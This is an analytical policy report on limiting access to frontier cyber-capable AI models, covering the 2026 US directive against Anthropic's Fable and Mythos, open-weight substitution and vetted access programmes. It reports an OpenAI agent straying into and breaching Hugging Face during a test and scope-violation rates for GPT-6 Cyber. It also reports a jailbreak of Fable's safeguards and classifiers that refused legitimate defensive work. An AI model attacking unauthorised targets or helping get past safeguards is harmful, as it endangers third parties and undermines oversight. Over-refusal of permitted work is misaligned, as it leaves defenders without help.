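That irreversibility is central to the non-proliferation argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It treats rival powers and terrorists as separate problems. A rival power will build its own advanced AI, so the paper proposes deterring it from the most dangerous uses. Terrorists are harder to deter, but every government, including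 rival ones, has an interest in keeping weapons-grade abilities away from them.

They base their methods on controls for nuclear and chemical materials. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and developers would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the models. Hosted models would also have identity checks and revocable access. They would rule out publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, since one release would permanently give everyone those skills. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that biology is mainly a danger from rogue actors and is of less interest to a superpower.

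The case for restriction does not require a ban on foreigners. A terrorist may be a citizen of the country that built the model, and most foreigners are no threat. The comparison with nuclear materials also weakens with time, because enriching uranium still takes a large plant while the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. More recently, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) applies arms-control thinking to developers, whose decisions about whether and how to release a model can directly affect risk.

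Some Chinese scholars have reached a similar view of open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a proposal by Huang Li for a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026:

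- Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic, general-purpose open-source technology.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed.

Huang's list is much closer than the other to a rule against misuse. It specifies the harms, and it would keep dangerous weights from attackers inside China as well as abroad. But its cyber test is very broad. Most strong coding models can find some vulnerabilities, so a literal reading could bar nearly every frontier model from open release. An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu doubted that publishing the weights of China's largest models changes much. He or she told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. This argument is more reassuring about mass hacking than about weapons,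 where a few good answers might be enough. In the West, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a comparable proposal to release weights in tiers, based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context.

### Misuse and national advantage

Governments also restrict technology to stay ahead of rivals, and officials often cite this goal together with preventing misuse. The two goals can require opposite policies. Someone concerned only with misuse would want Chinese hospitals to get the patches that Mythos makes possible, and would worry about American criminals too, but someone seeking a military advantage might prefer a rival's networks to stay vulnerable.

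The official letter in June and the public defence in July gave different reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This risk overlaps with cyber misuse, since such agencies break into foreign networks. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also calls it odd that the letter relied on a rule about a defined set of countries to exclude all foreign nationals. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, was less specific, telling Congress in July that the decision rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global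 (2026).

A third aim is control over the companies. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and cited the action against Anthropic as proof that the government would use them (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to the terms quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026). These terms fit the aim of control and the misuse argument better than they fit Lutnick's letter, because none of them limits which foreigners may use the models.

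## The case that splitting access raises misuse

Critics of national restrictions think that a ban mostly changes which model people use. Someone who loses access to a well-guarded American model switches to another, often a Chinese open-weight model with weaker safeguards, and runs it where no provider can see the requests. Foreign defenders have to switch too, and they lose more than attackers do, because a hospital can't regain access by buying a stolen account as a criminal can. They conclude that attackers end up almost as capable as before and harder to detect, while their targets are less well defended.

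The most general version of the claim comes from Gomes (2026), who writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may displace risks instead of reducing them. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, was writing about limits on open-weight models, but the reasoning also applies to a ban on foreign users. Most other critics were responding to the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. They mainly predict that excluded countries will turn to other models, and few go on to argue that more attacks would follow.

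### Where excluded users go

Switching models adds danger only if the new model has weaker safeguards than the old one. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, an article for the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that the directive left a comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 and a preview of Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and Mythos succeeded more often. Foreigners who lost access to Fable could therefore get a weaker form of the same ability from GPT-5.5. Because they would still be using a monitored American service, this kind of switching makes a ban pointless but not harmful.

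Other critics expect countries to go further and turn away from American models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries may avoid American AI altogether if Washington can withdraw it at will, and would probably choose Chinese models instead. Marta Granados Hernández argues in an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, that restriction encourages allies as well as rivals to look for alternatives. RUSI expects excluded countries to rely more on open-weight models and accept being some months behind. It notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

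These predictions concern governments and ordinary customers, but one documented switch involved a defender. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an AI agent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The team finished the work by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), the episode added to fears that American guardrails would drive customers to Chinese rivals. The refusals had nothing to do with nationality, but the case shows how quickly a skilled team can replace a model it can't use.

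Evidence about attackers is mixed. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) quotes TeamT5's chief analyst, who called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". However, according to OODA Loop's summary of Bloomberg's article, the researchers couldn't always identify which model the hackers used. A rise in attacks after the groups adopted AI also doesn't establish that AI caused it, or that the hackers would have chosen an American model if they could.

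Many attackers still go to considerable trouble to use hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who used Claude against about fifty organisations even though Anthropic does not serve China. Russian-speaking criminals tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways. The vendor Transmit Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal forums mention ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Forum mentions are a crude measure of use, but they suggest that convenience matters to criminals.

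Gomes's evidence also fits evasion better than substitution. Smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. In both cases, people kept using what the rules prohibited. This behavior raises e, the share who evade a ban, in the earlier calculation, but the danger comes from s, the share who switch to a less protected model.

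### Whether the alternative is good enough

Even an attacker who does switch models may be worse off, depending on the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control through any of 41 flaws in a browser component, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, gained it through about 20. On a 32-step simulated network, however, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, the same rate that Cody gives for GPT-5.5.

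An attacker who needs a new browser exploit would therefore lose a lot by switching to Kimi K3, but one who wants to break into a poorly defended network might lose much less. Similarly, according to Lawfare, open-weight models speed up expert hackers but can't yet run a whole campaign on request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

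Most people who switch are harmless, so downloads and market share are poor measures of misuse. If a million customers move to a Chinese model and ten of them would attack someone, the direct effect on misuse comes from those ten. The others could still matter indirectly, by giving a developer with weak safeguards more revenue and people building tools for its models. Nobody has measured how much this adds to attackers' abilities.

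### What providers' records are worth

The argument is stronger on monitoring. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found and disrupted operations that included espionage, extortion and possible biological misuse. In one, a group with apparent links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations. The group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic could describe the group's tools, targets and methods, and says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. OpenAI publishes a similar series, which includes *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

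Such information can protect people even after the attacker has moved to another model. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no such records. In the earlier calculation, losing these records reduces both the share of attempts that safeguards stop and the share that defenders stop.

Records may matter even more in biology, because a hacker leaves traces in the victim's network, while someone planning to release a pathogen may leave none with the victims until it is too late to prevent the release. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists whose work could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic chose to be cautious because it couldn't tell whether their purposes were legitimate, so some of the blocked work may have been useful research.

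Users who move to a Chinese-hosted service still leave records, but Lee says the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of them. Lee also describes a July 2026 attack in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, could not determine which model the attackers had used.

Supporters of restriction can reply that monitoring often comes too late. The Russian-linked group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a provider's paying customers, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two American hosted models to help break into at least 14 companies. Investigators learned this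 from the hacker's own working files, so it is possible to find out about AI-assisted attacks without providers' records.

Providers also see a skewed sample of attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* discusses 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, two thirds of which used AI to write malicious software. It cautions that more sophisticated attackers may choose models that Anthropic can't monitor. If so, the records lost through a ban would mostly be about less careful attackers. Records also deter people only if someone acts on them. Anthropic could ban the Changsha group's accounts, but arresting its members would be up to the Chinese authorities.

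### New national models and divided testing

Exclusion may also lead governments to support their own models, as RUSI and CEPA both expect. If less experienced teams build them, the safeguards may be worse, though neither source shows that this has happened. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can't keep up with the leaders, since two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. A typical national model would therefore be weaker than the open-weight models attackers can already download, or adapted from one. This concern applies mainly to the few countries that could build something close to the frontier.

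Divided access could also make dangerous models harder to study. RUSI says that developers and governments have no shared definition of adequate access for outside testers, who need more access to find jailbreaks as models improve. National limits would add another barrier. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model was announced and four days before Moonshot released the weights. If China also blocked foreign access to its hosted models, other governments might learn about a dangerous ability much later.

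Rival blocs seem to exchange little threat information now, so splitting access would interrupt little of it. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* comes from an unofficial US-China dialogue whose members are still exploring whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by criminals and terrorists. A wider split might prevent that coordination from starting.

### Who is delayed more

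Commey tests the claim about defenders with a mathematical model. The model gives sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each a constant rate at which they find an adequate substitute for a withheld AI system, λ_S for attackers and λ_D for defenders. The probability of having found one after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes for the restricted model at a faster rate (λ_S) than defenders do (λ_D). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 61% of attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Releasing the model openly at the start would have given access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

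Amateurs, whom Commey calls opportunistic attackers, complicate this result. They may have almost no way to find a substitute for a restricted model, so open release would give nearly all of them a capability they lacked. If they are numerous or destructive enough, restriction can be better than open release, even though it delays defenders more than it delays sophisticated attackers.

Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under controlled access was best in 18% of them. That share was 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. The overall share ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions, so these figures are not probabilities that a policy is right. Nobody has measured how long real attackers and defenders take to find substitutes. The comparison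 is also between controlled access and publishing weights, whereas the usual alternative to a nationality ban is a hosted model with safeguards. A hosted model helps amateurs less than open weights would, so the case against a ban is somewhat easier to make.

### Toner's argument against non-proliferation

In a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Toner gives a different reason to doubt restriction. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, or a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed ability falls quickly. An ability that first requires a huge data centre may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Keeping it from terrorists would then require monitoring more and more people and machines, with less and less success.

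Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and every landowner is a suspect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

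This argument implies that restriction loses its effect, which is weaker than claiming that it increases misuse. Toner still thinks that limits on chips can work against frontier targets. The argument supports the stronger claim only if restriction also takes time and money away from defence. The Stimson Center argues that it does, noting that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency CISA for 2027. But a government can restrict access and fund defence at the same time, and nothing suggests that the restrictions caused the proposed cut.

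One reader who replied to Toner feared that attack might be so much easier than defence that no amount of preparation would suffice. Another answered that if society is already that vulnerable, the rarity of catastrophic attacks suggests that few people want to commit them. In a separate comment, a reader warned that governments might be unable to return to non-proliferation after allowing AI to spread. This is true for models with published weights, and it is a reason to delay release while the danger is uncertain. Toner concedes that there may also be too little time to prepare.

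### When both sides restrict

Some supporters of restriction would answer the substitution argument by restricting open models too, as Hendrycks and colleagues would for the most dangerous open weights. The Stimson Center opposes limiting open models, partly because research and poorer countries depend on them. But it concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, which narrows the dispute to how long a restriction should last and what defenders do in the meantime.

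The substitution argument is strongest when only the United States restricts access and Chinese developers keep releasing better open models. China's government can stop those releases, though the US government can't. If China's draft limits of October 2026 take effect and its developers comply, excluded users will have fewer new models to move to. They will still have every model already published, so p_O will not fall, but it may rise more slowly.

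## The case for selecting users instead of countries

A third group wants developers to decide access user by user, based on who the user is, what the model can do and how the developer provides it. Limits by country treat everyone in a country alike, and this group considers nationality a poor sign of intent. For example, a US ban on foreign users would exclude a Kenyan hospital's security team but still allow access to an American extortion gang.

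The wording of a request is often no better a guide to the user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to fix the code or to attack someone who runs it. A classifier that sees only the request has to allow it for both kinds of user or block it for both. This is why commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its own break-in. A provider that knew who was asking could have made an exception.

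Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, split any decision about access into three choices: which part of a model to share, what people may do with it, and which groups may do so. A developer might let the public ask questions, let outside researchers retrain the model, and show the weights to nobody. A nationality ban settles only the third choice, and does so crudely. But Kembery and colleagues conceded there was little evidence about how much harm or benefit each choice leads to.

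### How a trusted access programme works

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models that the June directive suspended, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is the public version. When its classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model answers instead. VKTR, a technology news site, says this happens in less than 5% of sessions. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing.

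The boundary between the two versions can move. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use the next version of Fable to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic has also worked with the US government to develop a separate programme for biologists, which has enrolled its first participants.

In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

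| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

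An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant proves who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
2. The applicant describes the work. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house testers also need evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.
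3. The organisation attests that its own accounts are secure. The two higher tiers require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.
4. Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards for the approved accounts. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, and the biology safeguards don't change.
5. Anthropic keeps records of use to look for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

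None of the listed requirements concerns citizenship, but applicants need an Anthropic account, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. The programme therefore selects users only within the countries the company already serves.

### OpenAI's programme and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. By April it was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme in two. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review, and Daybreak Red also covers offensive work such as simulated attacks.

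OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, first to a select group of approved Red customers. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026), these customers' API requests must by default come from approved networks, so a stolen key alone should not be enough to use the model.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened when OpenAI's own agents strayed there during a test. OpenAI tested the new model by giving it a difficult assignment surrounded by services that were deliberately easy to hack, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. OpenAI observed no violations when it added the instructions.

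This is good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about misuse, because a dishonest customer can name a victim's network as the authorised target, and a model that stays within scope will then attack that network.

Riley also reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra except on long, multi-step tasks. If so, approved customers benefit more from fewer refusals than from added capability. An attacker who jailbroke Astra would then have most of the capability that the vetting is meant to restrict.

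### Who gets in, and what they have found

The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were all American. In June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. It chose partners whose code many others depend on. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

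Selection by user replaced selection by country only briefly. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the company was coordinating with the US government on admitting others. A vetting programme can therefore become a national restriction without any change in its design if the government has a say in whom the developer approves.

The programmes have found many software flaws. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. The researchers also wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of most servers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber* (Shao, 2026) reports that 588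 of these were previously unknown, and that the total was more than five times what researchers had achieved in July with GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures count flaws, not prevented attacks. Anthropic itself says that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching what the models find.

### Large firms and small ones

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start but objects that it goes to companies that can afford the compliance work. The maintainers of the open-source software those companies run have no security budget and will be exposed when similar models spread.

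Anthropic's requirements partly support this. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access needs proof of a mature security programme, such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must be at least a year old and have two certified testers. Independent researchers can't apply at all. These rules don't mention national income, but the evidence they require will be easier to produce in richer countries than in poorer ones.

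Developers' main answers include a low access tier with light checks and credits for defenders. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a paid subscription, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits.

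One answer is to share the model's results without giving access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the risk is highest when someone can prompt the model directly. In Anthropic's scanning product, Mythos reads a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and the customer cannot ask it for an exploit. This could protect organisations that would never pass the vetting. But a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, so the product is meant only for code that the customer owns. That condition is hard to apply to open-source code, which anyone can copy. Anthropic also offered the scanner first to customers on its enterprise plan, who are not the people O'Shei is worried about.

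Selecting users is also difficult because there are so many to vet. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the strongest cyber tools. Vetting that many has to be quick and mostly automatic, which makes it easier to fool.

### Secret criteria and dishonest users

Kembery and colleagues urged developers in 2024 to publish clear criteria for extending and withdrawing access. Anthropic now publishes detailed requirements, but meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. It reviews applications for the top tier case by case with the US government, with no set deadline. A rejected foreign utility may not learn whether the problem was its security or its country. Some secrecy may be justified because impostors could use a complete list of criteria to work out which documents to forge.

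Identity checks establish who someone is but not what they intend. A criminal with a clean record and a real passport could pass the lightest tier, and an intelligence agency could set up a genuine security firm. Honest members can also lose control of their access, as happened when outsiders reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

A wrongly approved attacker is more likely to succeed than one using the public version, because the programme removes most of the safeguards. In the worked model, which uses invented rates, the public version stops 90% of attempts and a fifth of the rest succeed. If 100 would-be attackers make one attempt each, 2 succeed. If a vetted tier wrongly approves 5 of the 100 and no safeguards stop those five, one of them succeeds on average. The other 95 use the public version and add 1.9 successes, for a total of 2.9. If defenders used to stop half of the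 successful attacks, they would now have to stop about two thirds to keep the harm from rising.

The programme is worth having if access helps defenders that much, or if few attackers get through. The calculation probably overstates the danger, because providers know who approved users are, keep records of their use, and still block some requests. Attackers who have been identified also have more reason to fear being caught.

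Logging has gaps, however. Anthropic lets some organisations use the programme without retaining their data. Enterprise customers on its new system will keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects trade secrets and may catch a rogue employee, but it is a much weaker safeguard if the organisation itself is the attacker.

### Models that anyone can download

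Vetting by American companies has no effect on a model that people already have. Kimi K3 has been free to download since July, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that put it within one generation of American frontier models. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. If that estimate is right, trusted access gives defenders a head start of about a year at most.

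Some people who favour selecting users would therefore do so for open-weight models too. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that government AI safety institutes test models against specific threats and set thresholds. Developers could publish the weights of models that stay below the thresholds. If a model crosses a threshold but is valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved researchers. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment, without downloading the weights. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

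The middle tier is the most fragile, because a single researcher who leaks the file makes the model permanently public. Licence terms help little. Meta's forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Training methods that would make dangerous skills hard to restore are at an early stage. The scheme also needs developers everywhere to take part, because a single firm that ignores the thresholds can supply everyone.

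Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The focus then moves from the weights to the other things a user needs. The most obvious is computing power, which US chip rules already restrict, but those rules do little to stop a small group with a few machines.

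AI companies can also intervene when a developer tries to distill their models, before that developer publishes anything. Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, which identity checks would make more expensive. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began blocking a common technique for extracting the model's reasoning.

Cloud companies could apply the same idea to open-weight models by checking who rents large amounts of computing power. They would miss anyone who uses their own hardware, and they usually know less about what a customer is doing than a company that hosts the model itself.

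## Whether limits by nationality can be enforced

A limit by nationality works only if someone can identify foreign users and keep them out. The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order after 18 days, during which the public never had access to a service limited to Americans.

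### The directive and its reversal

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable, found a way around some of its safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the finding almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

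At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic sent the models to any other country or gave them to a foreign person anywhere. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it also covered foreign employees of other US companies and the cyber defenders of international partners. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

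Lutnick may have wanted the models taken down. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after realising from the letter that Anthropic would have to take them down, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If the official is right, the department never expected Anthropic to sort its users by nationality.

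Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes to Fable's safeguards. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, judged the first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. On 26 June a second letter reopened Mythos to a list of approved organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted those organisations' and Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick could still change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

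Within two weeks the department had stopped deciding access by nationality and was approving organisations instead. An Indian engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos again, but the foreign partners who had used it to check their own software until 12 June could not, because every approved organisation was from the United States.

The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. This ended the dispute without giving the government any new way to keep foreigners out. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the department can bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks the commitments on security and reporting described earlier. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to work beside government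 testers and computing power for the tests.

### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique in Amazon's report as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. All eight other models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit reproduced it, including Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. An attacker abroad could therefore have done the same work with a downloaded copy of Kimi.

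Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon happened to find. A model that can repeat one finding may still be far worse at making new ones. In the joint British and American test described earlier, even the later and stronger Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws.

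That gap is close to what worried officials, who were less concerned with the flaws in the report than with the abilities behind Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), a WIRED report, says the NSA believed that someone could remove those safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that Haiku could write the same exploit, because if someone widened the workaround, the public would have the full abilities of Mythos, which Haiku can't supply.

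Nobody has published evidence that the workaround could be widened. S&P Global reports that Kessler of BIS, in his July testimony, pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses models, but the department has not released its evaluation. Members of Congress had asked for the factual basis of the order on 18 June, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Accounts of CAISI's opinion conflict. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, whereas the official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had rejected the first round of fixes.

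The two sides also disagree about the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. It had also stated at launch that no model can fully resist jailbreaks, and by the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. On the public record, Anthropic has the stronger argument about Amazon's report, but it is unknown whether a determined attacker could have gone further.

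### The price of the fix

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Fable already blocked many such requests because Anthropic had set a wide safety margin, and that some security professionals had complained that it interfered with ordinary defensive work.

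Even a small rise in false alarms affects many people, because almost all requests are harmless. As a made-up example, if one coding request in 10,000 came from an attacker and the new classifier wrongly blocked an extra 1% of the harmless ones, it would block about 100 more harmless requests for each hostile one it could catch.

The classifier's benefit to the public is unclear. When it blocks a request, Fable passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison. An attacker who sends the exact request in Amazon's report may therefore still get a usable answer, unless Opus's own safeguards stop it. The classifier is more useful if it also blocks stronger variants of the technique, but Anthropic has published nothing about those.

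### What 18 days can show

The shutdown provides almost no evidence about misuse. Anthropic cut off Americans and foreigners alike, leaving no comparison group. Fable had been public for only three days, too short for attackers to come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and users who expected Fable back within weeks had little reason to switch developers permanently.

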